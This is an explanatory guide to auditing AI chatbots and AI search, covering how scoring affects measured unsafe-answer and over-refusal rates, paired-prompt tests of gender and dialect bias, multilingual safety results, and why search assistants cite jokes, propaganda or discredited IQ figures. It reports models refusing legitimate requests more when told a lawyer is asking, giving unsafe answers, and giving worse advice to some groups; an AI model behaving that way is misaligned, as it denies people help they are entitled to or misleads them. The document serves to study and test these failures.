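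The scoring rule can matter more than any of this. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found that changing the scorer affected the measured rate of unsafe answers more than changing the set of prompts did. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* compared two judges and found that their results had a correlation of 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for borderline harmful answers. Investigators should therefore write down in advance how they will score an answer that begins with a warning and then helps, or that gives only part of what the user wanted.

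*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that bad scoring accounts for much of the reported sensitivity to wording. In tests of seven models, rigid scoring methods often marked correct answers wrong because the answers used unexpected words. The differences between prompts shrank substantially when a model judged the answers. This is a serious objection to studies that search for fixed phrases, but less so to Zhou and colleagues, who used a model as their judge and still found changes. They also tried a phrase-matching program, which labelled less than 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

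Counting only refusals can also mislead. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused less often in one form than in the standard form (58.6% against 71.4%) but also gave fewer unsafe answers (7.8% against 14.9%). The gap between refusal rates and unsafe-answer rates may be larger in models whose training rewards safe answers rather than refusals. OpenAI compared the two training methods in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) and used safe-answer training for GPT-5 Thinking.

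The test can also show that wording was not the main cause of a change in refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that models refused more often when a prompt began by saying that the request came from a lawyer or a supreme court. To check whether the phrasing was responsible, the researchers paraphrased these openings. Llama refused 11 of 200 requests with one version of the lawyer opening and 12 with the other. Another model, Apertus, went from 34 refusals to 57 with the paraphrase, so phrasing had some effect on the size of the increase. But refusals stayed far above the level without any such opening, which suggests that the claim of legal authority was the main cause.

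### Are failures just "uncommon queries"?

Companies sometimes respond to bad outputs by arguing that hardly anyone would ask the questions that produced them. When AI Overviews gave a series of absurd answers in May 2024, a Google spokesperson called the examples "generally very uncommon queries" (Fortune, 2024). In a blog post that month, Google (2024) said that practically no one had asked "How many rocks should I eat?" before screenshots of the answer spread. It also reported policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that showed an Overview. Google made a similar argument in 2026 about an outside accuracy test, saying it "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching" (The Star, *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?*, 2026).

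The argument is somewhat persuasive as a claim about frequency. OpenAI estimates that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with its model GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. It also warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult tests do not represent ordinary use. The 370 requests in the August study do not represent ordinary use either, because the researchers selected them for being harmful, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27.8% is not an estimate of how often its users receive unsafe answers.

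At OpenAI's estimated rate, a billion conversation turns would still contain about 86,000 violations of the harassment policy alone. Google's figure counts unique queries, so a bad answer to a query that a million people type counts only once.

A rare wording can also express a common need. Google says that 15% of the searches it sees every day are new. Some of those must concern new events, but others will be familiar questions in unfamiliar words. Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback* acknowledged that some of the failed queries in 2024 were rare, but noted that many were ordinary, such as how to get cheese to stick to pizza. Many of those failures came from poor sources rather than a failure to refuse, so the August study does not explain them. The study does show that a model can handle a request safely in its standard wording but fail on a machine paraphrase of it.

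An outsider can test part of the company's defence by asking the same question in several everyday ways. If the ordinary versions fail too, the reported query was not a rare exception. If only the original fails, the company may be right that few people will see the answer, but it still has a fault to explain. Only the company can check, from its logs, how many people have seen the answer.

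## Testing whether signs of who is asking changed the answer

The wording of a request also carries clues about who wrote it. A name may suggest a sex or ethnic group, dialect and spelling may hint at where someone grew up, and some users state who they are. So an investigator who has tested neutral rewordings still has to check whether two people with the same need would get different answers.

Deleting explicit clues to who is asking may not stop a model from treating groups differently. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, removed gender markers from patients' messages and asked each model to guess the patient's sex. When they grouped the patients by these guesses, they still found gaps between the groups in the medical advice. Some of the gap may reflect differences in the patients' complaints rather than their guessed sex, since each model had only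 the message to guess from.

### When a difference is appropriate

Some answers should depend on who is asking. A chatbot should ask a 30-year-old woman with lower abdominal pain whether she might be pregnant, as a doctor would, but it has no reason to ask a man. Sex has no bearing on whether a deep cut needs stitches, so a chatbot that sends men with deep cuts to a clinic and tells women to bandage them at home is biased.

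Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, uses a formal version of this idea called counterfactual fairness. Write A for the person's sex, X for everything else about them, and Ŷ for the model's output. The model is fair to someone of sex a if, for every possible output y,

P(Ŷ[A←a] = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ[A←a′] = y | A = a, X = x)

The left side is the probability of the output for the person as they are, and the right side is its probability if their sex were a′ and nothing else about them changed. The rule compares probabilities, so a model that samples its tokens can give two different answers without breaking it.

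The rule makes sense only if everything else can stay the same. Rickman removed care records that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence, because changing the pronouns would not have left a comparable situation. Gourabathina and colleagues left out ovarian and prostate cancer for a similar reason. These exclusions make the comparisons fair, but neither study can detect bias in the care of conditions that mostly affect one sex.

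Someone who asks in Swahili should get an answer in Swahili, and a plainly worded question may call for a plainly worded answer. The answer should still contain the same warnings and next steps that anyone else asking the same question would get.

### The paired-prompt test

Paired prompts are two requests that are identical except for one feature, such as the dialect or the gender of the person described. The UK guidance *AI Insights* calls for such tests, which it calls "counterfactual testing", in high-risk uses such as job screening, loan approval and medical triage. As with rewording, testers hold everything else fixed, check that both versions describe the same need, run them equally often and compare the result with the noise floor. Paired prompts also need a few extra precautions.

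1. Choose one feature and signal it in several ways. A single name can suggest ethnicity, age and social class all at once, so each group needs many names.
2. Remove names, pronouns and other clues from the answers before anyone scores them.
3. Test the judge by giving it texts that differ only in the chosen feature.

Changing only the signs of who is asking is harder than it looks. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) examined a collection of tweets that earlier researchers had used to test models for dialect bias. Each tweet was in African American English and was paired with a version in standard American English. The crowdworkers who wrote the standard versions had often made them more formal, and in over 10% of pairs the original contained more swear words. A model that responded worse to the originals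 might therefore have been reacting to the swearing rather than the dialect.

Rickman's study shows why it matters to test scoring programs for bias before using them to evaluate models. Rickman started with three programs that score how positive a text is, but dropped one because it gave different scores to the male and female versions of the same care records. If Rickman had kept it, he might have mistaken the program's bias for bias in the models.

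### A worked example with 500 pairs

Suppose an investigator sends each of 500 messages to a health chatbot twice, once as if from a man and once as if from a woman. A judge records whether each answer advises seeing a doctor, without being able to tell which version of the message it answers. The results below are invented.

| | Woman told to see a doctor | Woman told to stay at home |
|---|---|---|
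| **Man told to see a doctor** | 380 | 34 |
| **Man told to stay at home** | 16 | 70 |

The chatbot sends the man to a doctor in 414 cases (82.8%) and the woman in 396 (79.2%). Both get the same advice in 450 pairs, so, as in the rewording test, only the other 50 count. Of those, the chatbot sends only the man to a doctor in 34 and only the woman in 16. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time.

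An investigator who ignored the pairing would probably miss this, because two unrelated groups of 500 people would show a gap at least as large as 414 versus 396 by chance about 15% of the time.

Suppose the investigator reruns the male version and 40 of the 500 outcomes change, 21 in one direction and 19 in the other. Most of the 50 disagreements between the sexes may then be random variation. The finding still stands, because random variation should not systematically favour men. The best estimate of the effect is the difference between the two directions, 34 − 16 = 18 pairs, or 3.6 percentage points.

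As with rewording, an even split would not rule out an effect. If the 50 pairs had split 25 to 25 and the noise floor were only ten changes, sex would still be changing the advice on some messages.

The calculation assumes the pairs are independent. Fifty messages with ten pairs of names each make 500 pairs, but they provide much less evidence than 500 different messages.

### Dialect and Amazon's Rufus

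Harvey and colleagues tested Rufus, the shopping assistant in Amazon's app. They took example questions published by Amazon and rewrote them in five other varieties of English: African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean. They then made each version progressively less formal by removing capitals, removing punctuation and adding typing errors. This produced 720 prompts, which they entered by hand. Repeating a prompt consistently gave the same response, so differences between responses to different versions were unlikely to be random.

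Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to those in standard American English. It also asked for clarification or said it lacked information more often when the prompt was in Indian or Singaporean English. Typing errors widened the gaps.

The researchers traced many of the failures to a missing "is", as in "This jacket machine washable?" Speakers of African American and Singaporean English often leave the verb out. When a question about a specific product included "is", Rufus answered incorrectly 6 times out of 108 (6%). When the verb was missing from otherwise identical questions, Rufus failed 25 times out of 36 (69%), searching for other products instead of answering.

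That is strong evidence, because the gap is huge and the failure is easy to recognise. It also suggests that Rufus may have treated a question without a verb as a list of search terms. This would require no learned prejudice against people who write that way, but they would still get worse service.

Outsiders who cannot run hundreds of prompts by hand can sometimes test a copy of the product instead. Harvey and colleagues gave another model, GPT-4o-mini, a system prompt that someone had posted online as Rufus's. The copy matched the real Rufus more than 90% of the time in whether it gave an unsure response. But it had no access to Amazon's product pages, so they could not use it to check whether the answers were correct.

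### Gender in care notes

Social workers in England can increasingly use language models to summarise long case records. Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, took records of 617 older people from a London local authority and made a male and a female version of each. Four models summarised both versions at six length limits, producing 29,616 summaries.

Llama 3, released by Meta in 2024, showed no significant gender differences, but Google's Gemma, from the same year, showed many. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one pair of summaries, the man's listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "subsequent health complications".

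The gap arose mainly because Gemma left out women's conditions, not because it invented conditions for men. Rickman searched the summaries for 54 medical terms that did not appear in the original records and found only 18 cases across all four models.

The tone scores are less convincing because the two remaining programs for scoring tone barely agreed, with a correlation of 0.09. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the word counts and the paired examples. The study also did not measure whether social workers who read the summaries would give women less care. Rickman argues that they might, because councils allocate care according to need.

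Llama 3's result is unusual. In the review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, 15 of the 16 studies that looked for gender bias found it. Studies that find nothing are often harder to publish, which may inflate that figure. Rickman's comparison still shows that two models of similar size and age can behave very differently, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

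### Typing style and medical advice

Gourabathina and colleagues at MIT made nine kinds of change to patients' messages, including typing errors, extra spaces, hesitant wording and colourful language. Four models, the largest of them GPT-4, then answered three questions: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they should receive a resource such as a test. The researchers also reran the original messages to measure how much the answers varied without any changes, and subtracted that variation from every result.

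All nine changes affected the advice on managing at home. The share of recommendations that changed was between 5.4 and 12.9 percentage points above the noise floor. Colourful language had the largest effect, but a model wrote those versions, which were longer than the originals and may have altered the meaning slightly. The extra spaces, which raised the rate of changed advice by 6.4 points, are better evidence because a simple program inserted them and they cannot have changed any medical fact.

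The university's summary, MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, reported a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to manage at home for all nine changes. In the paper, that figure covers shifts in either direction. Shifts towards less care on this question rose by 1.0 to 6.5 points, and the rise for typing errors was too small to distinguish from noise.

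For these messages, the models more often told patients to manage at home when a clinician had judged that they needed care. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this problem.

The study also found that women received more harmful errors than men after some of the changes. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the study compared different patients with different complaints, rather than two versions of the same message.

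In September 2026, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues published a follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity*, in which they gave the same kinds of case to ten physicians and five models. GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority verdict on 91.7% of the original cases, slightly more than individual physicians did (90.5%). When patients used colourful language, its agreement rate fell by 10.1 points.

The rewording might have changed the patient's apparent condition, and with it the appropriate advice. To check, the researchers looked only at cases where the physicians' majority verdict had stayed the same. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by an average of 3.6 points, and that of Qwen2.5, a smaller open model, by 13.0. The physicians' own scores barely changed, partly because the researchers had selected cases on which physicians were stable.

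In the follow-up, the models mostly recommended too much care, while the earlier study had emphasised cases where models recommended too little. The two studies used different sets of models. Both show that style can change medical advice, but neither gives an investigator grounds to assume which way the advice will shift.

### Simple wording and newer models

In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They wrote 4,320 versions of 60 low-risk health questions, varying the language (English or Chinese), the formality, and whether the writer seemed to know much about health. Another model scored each answer for missing information from 1 to 5, where 5 was the worst.

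All five models gave less complete answers to questions that suggested the asker knew little about health. The average effect was small, about 0.12 points on the scale. Informal wording by itself made no difference, and the models gave slightly more complete answers to Chinese questions than to English ones overall. Medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers, so the problem was missing information.

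Whether this counts as bias depends on what the answers left out. Leaving out warnings or next steps is clearly harmful, but a person who asks a simple question may not want an account of how bone cells absorb calcium. The researchers counted both kinds of omission together, though they did not penalise plain language.

### African languages

A person's language can also change how a model handles harmful requests. Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, tested 16 models on such requests in English and in African languages. They labelled each response as unsafe, a refusal or off-target. In an off-target response, the model neither refused nor did what the user asked, often because it seemed not to have understood.

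On average, models refused 78.1% of the time in English and 62.7% in six African languages. Off-target answers accounted for most of the difference, rising from 6.1% to 20.1%. Unsafe answers rose only from 15.8% to 17.2%. The table shows the percentages for some of the models.

| Model | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, African languages | Off-target, English | Off-target, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
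| GPT-4o | 16.5 | 23.5 | 4.5 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| Grok-3 | 32.8 | 31.5 | 7.8 | 22.7 |
| Grok-4.3 | 17.9 | 11.6 | 3.4 | 10.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.1 | 15.6 | 9.1 | 8.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.4 | 16.6 | 2.7 | 14.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9 | 32.6 | 5.0 | 24.0 |

Newer models from OpenAI and xAI failed much less often than their predecessors. GPT-5.2 improved on GPT-4o even though the researchers had discarded some candidate prompts that GPT-5.2 easily refused, which made the test harder for it. But Google's Gemma 4 gave more unsafe and more off-target answers in African languages than Gemma 3.

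The finding that off-target answers outnumbered unsafe ones is less certain. It relies on labels from GPT-4.1, so Akinode and colleagues asked native speakers to label 1,500 responses from five of the models. The speakers judged nearly equal shares unsafe (32.7%) and off-target (32.3%). GPT-4.1 agreed with their majority label only 65.1% of the time. Agreement ranged from 79.8% for Swahili to 57.0% for Amharic, the language in which the speakers found the most off-target answers.

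Off-target answers to harmful requests may do no harm, but ordinary users with harmless requests get them too. On harmless requests, 12% of GPT-5.2's answers were off-target in English, compared with 29% in Amharic. A lower rate of unsafe answers in a language may therefore mean only that the model works poorly in that language.

### Do artificial prompts represent real users?

Most of these studies used artificially written or altered prompts, and real people may write differently. Harvey and colleagues altered theirs with Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules documented by linguists. The underlying database lists 76 features for Appalachian English but only 32 for Chicano English, and many of the Chicano English prompts came out identical to the originals. The audit found no significant gap for Chicano English, but so many unchanged prompts make this weak evidence of equal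 service.

The program also leaves most vocabulary unchanged, so the audit may understate the problems that speakers of African American English have. It may also overstate them, because people who leave out "is" in conversation may include it when typing to a shopping assistant. Harvey and colleagues therefore claim only that there is bias against text in African American English, not that there is bias against Black Americans.

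Invented names have the same problem, because a name researchers choose for being distinctive may be uncommon among the people it is meant to represent.

The best solution is to have members of the group write the prompts, though this costs more. A cheaper check is to look in real messages for the feature that caused the failure. For example, Amazon could count how many questions to Rufus leave out the verb.

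In *MIRA*, Xu and colleagues also collected 300 real posts from health forums and social media. They found that models that left out more information when answering the artificial prompts also tended to leave out more when answering the real posts. This supports the paper's ranking of the models but does not show that simple wording caused the omissions in answers to real posts.

### Large gaps behind a small average

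A small average change can also hide a serious problem in individual models. Across the 16 models in *TukaBench*, switching to African languages raised the rate of unsafe answers by an average of 1.4 percentage points, but the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 more than doubled, while Grok-4's fell from 23.1% to 9.0%. Rates can differ widely between languages too. On prompts written for African settings, GPT-5.2 gave unsafe or off-target answers 16.0% of the time in Swahili and 43.1% in Amharic.

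The same can happen within a single paired test. Suppose that 60 of the 500 messages in the worked example concerned chest pain, and that the chatbot sent only the man to a doctor in 14 of those pairs and only the woman in one. That is a gap of 21.7 percentage points on a potentially fatal symptom. In the other 440 pairs, it would have sent only the man in 20 and only the woman in 15, a gap of 1.1 points that chance could easily explain.

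A split as uneven as 14 to 1 arises by chance about once in 1,000 tests. But an investigator who checks ten topics has about a 1 in 100 chance of finding at least one, and smaller imbalances will turn up much more often. It is therefore best to choose the groups and topics before looking at the results, and to confirm any unexpected gap with new messages.

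## Finding out why the search returned those sources

When people left "is" out of a question, Amazon's Rufus often searched for other products and so gave a different answer. Many bad answers from search assistants also come from the search. The model may summarise its sources faithfully, but the sources are wrong, one-sided or jokes. An investigator then has to work out why the search returned those pages when better ones may have existed.

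### How a bad page gets ahead

The software first rewrites the question as one or more search queries. It then finds pages that match, ranks them, and selects some for the model to read. A bad page can gain an advantage at any of these steps.

Rewriting can carry a user's mistake into the search. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that planted a wrong guess before a model searched a balanced mix of pages supporting the right and wrong answers. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, the guess did harm mainly at the search step. The two sets of pages used different vocabulary, so a query that repeated the guess's words would tend to find pages that agreed with it. The experiment can't show whether the models favoured the guess or just copied its words, but the list of sources would be lopsided in both cases.

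The simplest way to match a query to pages is to look for shared words. A standard formula called BM25 gives a page the following score for each word in the query, then adds the scores up:

w × f × (k + 1) ÷ (f + k × (1 − b + b × L/M))

Here w is a weight that is larger for rarer words, f is the number of times the page uses the word, L is the length of the page, M is the average length of all pages, and k and b are settings. If k is 1.2 and the page is of average length, the page scores w for using a word once and only 1.96w for using it ten times, so each repetition adds less than the one before. The formula doesn't measure whether a page is true, and a correct page that uses different words from the query may score zero.

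Matching by meaning is supposed to solve the problem of different words. The software compares the query's vector with each page's, often by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding up the results:

score = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

Google tells website owners that its systems understand synonyms and general meanings, so a page can match without using the searcher's exact words. But a page can be close in meaning to a question without answering it.

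Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, measured how often this goes wrong. They took articles in which earlier researchers had labelled individual facts and built pairs of documents that differed in only one respect, with 250 questions for each comparison. The models that matched documents to questions preferred documents that were short, had the key sentence at the start, repeated the name from the question, or spelled that name exactly as the question did. These preferences were often stronger than the preference for documents that contained the answer.

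One of their questions asked who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. A text that repeated the title three times but never named the publisher scored higher than one that did name it. When the researchers combined several of these biases, even the best models picked the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. A language model given the documents that the matching models picked answered 34% worse than it did with no documents.

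That test was deliberately harsh. The losing text about the game placed the answer among unrelated sentences about a town in Nigeria, which few real pages would do. The matching models were also research models, and commercial search engines use many other signals. The experiment shows which kinds of page to suspect, but not how often a product will choose them.

Matching by keywords sometimes works better than matching by meaning. In *SAGE* (2026), a test of search tools for AI research assistants, the keyword-based method BM25 consistently beat the meaning-based tools, while an earlier test had found the opposite. The documents in *SAGE* were about twice as long as those in the earlier test, and their answers were more spread out. In the earlier test, the first 512 tokens of a document were enough to answer 86.5% of the questions, which suits tools that mainly represent the start of a page.

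### Ranking and selection

Search engines also rank pages by signals such as how many other sites link to them, and people have exploited this for decades. Fortune recounts that in 2005 a search for "miserable failure" returned George W. Bush's official biography because pranksters had used those words to link to it from their own sites. The biography was genuine, but its ranking for that search made no sense.

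AI products appear to rank sources differently from ordinary search. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected results for 11,500 queries in December 2025 from ordinary Google Search, AI Overviews and the chatbot model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The top source came from one of the web's 1,000 most popular sites for 52.7% of queries in ordinary search, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. The AI products were also less likely to use government and educational sites.

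Obscure sites can be reliable, so for queries about American politicians the researchers also looked up the sources' credibility ratings, which existed for only about half of them. Questionable sites supplied 10.6% of the sources in ordinary search, 11.4% in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini. The gap between ordinary search and AI Overviews is small, so a bad source in an Overview may well have ranked highly in ordinary search too.

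The investigator can't assume that an AI Overview drew on the same pages as the ordinary search results. Each list had about nine pages, and on average they shared roughly three. Their average Jaccard similarity (the number of pages on both lists divided by the number on either) was 0.18.

A good page may also be missing because its publisher has opted out. Websites can block Google-Extended, a crawler that Google uses to gather material for Gemini. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, that all blocked the crawler and were never cited by Gemini, although each appeared for at least 20 queries in both ordinary search and AI Overviews. Google says the block does not affect AI Overviews, but AI Overviews also cited blocking sites less often than ordinary search did, and the researchers could not explain why.

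Finally, some assistants choose which search results to open. The open model Qwen3-Next went wrong at this step in the experiment with planted guesses. When the researchers told it to look for evidence against its leading guess, its rate of opening pages rose by 22.5 percentage points and its accuracy by 23.0. Telling it to open a source for each possible answer barely changed its accuracy. Three other models mostly went wrong in reading the pages they had opened, rather than in searching.

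### Rocks and glue

Google's AI Overviews gave absurd answers in May 2024, soon after Google began showing them to everyone in the United States. One Overview advised people to eat rocks, and another recommended using glue to keep cheese on a pizza.

In its blog post about the incident, Google attributed the advice on rocks to a data void, a question with so little reliable material that jokes or propaganda fill the results. Hardly any serious page discusses how many rocks a person should eat. The satirical newspaper The Onion had published an article on the subject, and a geological software company had republished it on its website. The Overview linked to what Google called one of the only websites that tackled the question.

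The search therefore found a page that matched the question almost perfectly. Republication probably made things worse, because an article about rocks looks more credible on a geology company's website than in a satirical newspaper.

The Overview recommended adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* traced the idea to the Reddit user Fucksmith, who had suggested it 11 years earlier. Google said that forums are often a great source of first-hand information but can sometimes give "less-than-helpful advice".

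The web is full of advice on making pizza, so a data void does not explain the glue answer. Removing the Reddit post from Google's index would have left plenty of real cooking advice, whereas removing the article about rocks would have left the Overview with almost nothing to summarise. Google should have shown no answer about rocks and chosen a better source for the one about pizza. An operator can check which kind of failure it has by deleting the bad page from the search results and seeing what replaces it.

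The web also changes after a case becomes famous. Fortune reported that AI Overviews were still recommending glue in June 2024. By then there were many news articles about glue and pizza, so anyone who reran the query was searching a different set of pages from the one available for the original answer. The investigator therefore needs the saved list of sources as well as the question.

Google limited its use of satire and forum posts after the incident, but its Overviews can still repeat jokes as fact. In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues searched for "who won jake paul or anthony joshua" before the two men's boxing match, when no reliable page could have named a winner. The Overview said that Paul had won. Of the several sources it cited, only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said so.

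### Richard Lynn's IQ figures

In October 2024 Wired reported that AI search products from Google, Microsoft and Perplexity were repeating national IQ figures compiled by the British psychologist Richard Lynn. Other researchers have discredited the figures, partly because many come from small and unrepresentative samples. Racist groups use the figures to argue that some peoples are naturally less intelligent than others.

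Google replied that it wanted AI Overviews to link to high-quality content, but that good pages might be scarce for some queries. It referred Scientific American to the same statement for the article *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of ‘Race Science’*. Google had given essentially the same explanation for the rocks.

The data void explanation is less convincing here, because scholars have written a great deal about why such figures are wrong. Their work may match the query badly. Someone who searches for "Kenya IQ" wants a number, and a page that lists countries beside numbers contains the right words and looks like an answer. A critique of Lynn's methods may not mention Kenya at all. If so, the void was a lack of trustworthy numbers, even though there were plenty of trustworthy pages. Only the companies' search records could confirm this, but an outsider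 can get some evidence by asking whether the figure for Kenya is reliable and seeing if the critiques appear.

Even an honestly measured national IQ score would need a date and an explanation. In the Scientific American opinion piece, the scientist David Robert Grimes says that IQ scores in Kenya rose by 26.3 points between 1984 and 1998 as nutrition, health and parents' literacy improved. An undated number presented as a country's IQ leaves out this kind of change and makes a difference in living conditions look like a fixed trait.

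A model could have produced this prejudiced output by copying the page it received, even if the model itself was not biased. Paired prompts might have missed the problem, because everyone who asked about Kenya could have received the same wrong figure.

### Small edits change the list

If the search depends on a query's exact wording, rewording the query should change the sources it returns. Grossman and colleagues tested this by editing 200 queries without changing their meaning. For example, they changed "what is" to "what's" or "United States" to "U.S.", or added or removed a question mark.

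They compared the lists of sources using rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to agreement near the top:

RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

A₁ is 1 if both lists have the same first page and 0 otherwise. A₂ is the share of the top two pages that the lists have in common, and so on. The researchers set p to 0.9, so each position counts for nine-tenths as much as the one above it. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0.

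They also measured the noise floor by running 100 unedited queries twice at the same time, and varied the device and the city.

| Comparison | AI Overviews | Gemini | Ordinary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same query, device and city | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Different city | 0.68 | not tested | 0.84 |
| Different device | 0.53 | not tested | 0.79 |
| Query with a small edit | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

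The edits lowered the similarity of AI Overviews' sources from 0.69 to 0.49, a larger drop than in ordinary search. Gemini's score hardly changed, but its source lists already varied so much that the score had less room to fall. The edited queries were a different set from the 100 that the researchers repeated, so some of the drop may reflect the choice of queries.

Switching between a phone and a desktop computer changed the Overviews' sources almost as much as editing the query did. An investigator who tries the original wording on a phone and a new wording on a desktop could easily mistake an effect of the device for an effect of the wording.

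The text of the answers changed along with the sources. For AI Overviews, the similarity of the source lists and the similarity of the texts had a correlation of 0.62, so differences in the sources account statistically for about 38% of the variation in the texts. This does not prove the sources caused the changes, because the model also received the edited question. *Answer Bubbles* (2026), another audit of AI search, found that biases in the choice of sources grow when the model writes its answer, so a slightly lopsided list may lead to a very lopsided summary.

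### Loaded questions

The edits in that study were neutral, but many real questions contain words that only one side of an argument uses. Those words may make the search return that side's pages.

*Google’s AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) describes how researchers at Australia's ADM+S Centre tested this with two conspiracy theories. One holds that the trails behind aircraft, which believers call "chemtrails", are part of a secret programme to modify the weather or climate. The other holds that "15-minute cities", a planning idea that aims to put daily needs within a short distance of home, are a plot to monitor and control residents. The researchers collected Google results for a week in January 2026, using general queries and queries in the language of believers, such as "15 minute city segregation".

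The loaded queries produced noticeably different Overviews. Most rejected the conspiracy theories, although often they just called them misinformation without explaining why. But 12.5% of the Overviews about 15-minute cities presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. For example, an Overview for the query "15 minute cities versus smart cities control" said that critics focused on the "control aspect", which it described as blurring the line between convenience and surveillance.

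Google told The Conversation, a news site that publishes articles by academics, that AI Overviews "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query". This is a fair description of how search works. When people who believe in a plot use the word "control" in a query, the search can return pages that promote the plot because those pages use the same word.

The results for chemtrails were better, perhaps because the theory is much older. After researchers criticised Google in 2015 for giving it visibility, the company demoted the worst results. *How Google Search and AI Overviews Respond to Query Variations* (Bruns, 2025) cites an earlier talk by Kasianenko, who reported that ordinary results about chemtrails varied with the theme of the query but not with whether it supported the theory. So loaded wording does not always bring up sources with the same slant. Wording seems to matter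 more for newer or less familiar claims, which have fewer good pages to compete with the bad ones.

Naming a source can have the same effect as using its language. Tech Policy Press describes an answer that Microsoft's Copilot gave in May 2024 about *Climate: The Movie*, a film that promotes climate denial. Copilot repeated the film's claims, with a reference for each. Experts had debunked nearly all of the claims, but pages about a film often come from people who like it.

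### Propaganda in chatbots, summaries and search results

Whether AI search is more vulnerable to false information than a list of links depends on the product, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each. The neutral question asked whether the event had happened, and the leading question assumed it had. One leading question, about a historic site that Russia had shelled, was "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?"

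*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a July 2026 test of six chatbots with web access and four search engines. The chatbots failed to challenge the false story they were asked about in 12 of 180 answers (6.7%), while ordinary search failed on 18 of 120 results pages (15%). Overall, the summaries above the search results did worse than either. Google's AI Overviews appeared for all but three of the questions and got most of them right, but Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half of the questions and mostly failed.

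The test was lenient towards ordinary search because a results page failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. A page could pass and still mislead a user who clicked on the wrong link. This makes the chatbots' lower failure rate more impressive. But they fully debunked the stories only about three-quarters of the time, and roughly 18% of their answers mixed truth and falsehood.

If all the results were independent, a gap as large as that between 12 in 180 and 18 in 120 would occur by chance only 2% or 3% of the time. But every product answered questions about the same 15 stories, so the results were not independent. The gap is good evidence about those stories but weaker evidence about propaganda in general.

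NPR found that AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as ordinary search results linked to them. Chatbots therefore probably did better because of how they used the pages, not because they avoided propaganda sites. In answers NPR quotes, ChatGPT pointed out that the numbers for a Taiwan petition seemed to come from Chinese state media, and Gemini identified the story about the monastery as Russian disinformation.

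Bad sources still did some harm. Anthropic's Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. The supply of good sources matters too. Abu-Fadel reports separate research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had covered and 76% of those that none had covered. Fact-checkers may choose stories that are easier to disprove, so their articles might not account for the whole difference.

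A data void can also exist in one language but not another. Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR about conspiracy theories that only a Turkish page had debunked. A chatbot found the page and summarised it in English. An English keyword search would probably not have found it.

### How to test the search

An investigator can find out whether the wording selected the sources by comparing a neutral version of the question with a loaded one.

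1. Start from the saved list of sources and add a full copy of each page. An operator should also save the rewritten queries and the pages that the search found but the model did not use.
2. Write a neutral and a loaded version of the question. Keep the topic and the type of question the same, as *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) did for questions about baby care and pregnancy.
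3. Run both versions several times, alternating between them, on the same device and in the same place. Alternating prevents a change in the search index from affecting only one version.
4. Compare the lists that each version produced with one another, then with the lists from the other version.

Suppose five runs of the neutral question share 70% of their sources on average, as do five runs of the loaded one, but a neutral list and a loaded list share only 35%. The wording probably changed the sources. To check, the investigator can split the ten lists into two groups of five in all 126 possible ways and, for each split, calculate how much more the lists overlap within groups than between them. If the wording had no effect, the neutral-loaded split would have only a 1 in 126 chance of producing the largest difference. If neutral and loaded lists had shared 68% of their sources, the wording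 would have made little difference to the search.

The next step is to check whether several pages took their information from the same source. Five websites that repeat one of Lynn's figures provide no more evidence than Lynn did. Shared phrases, identical numbers, the same mistakes and links to the same document all suggest copying, and the earliest page is often the source. If six of an answer's eight citations repeat one table, the answer has at most three independent sources.

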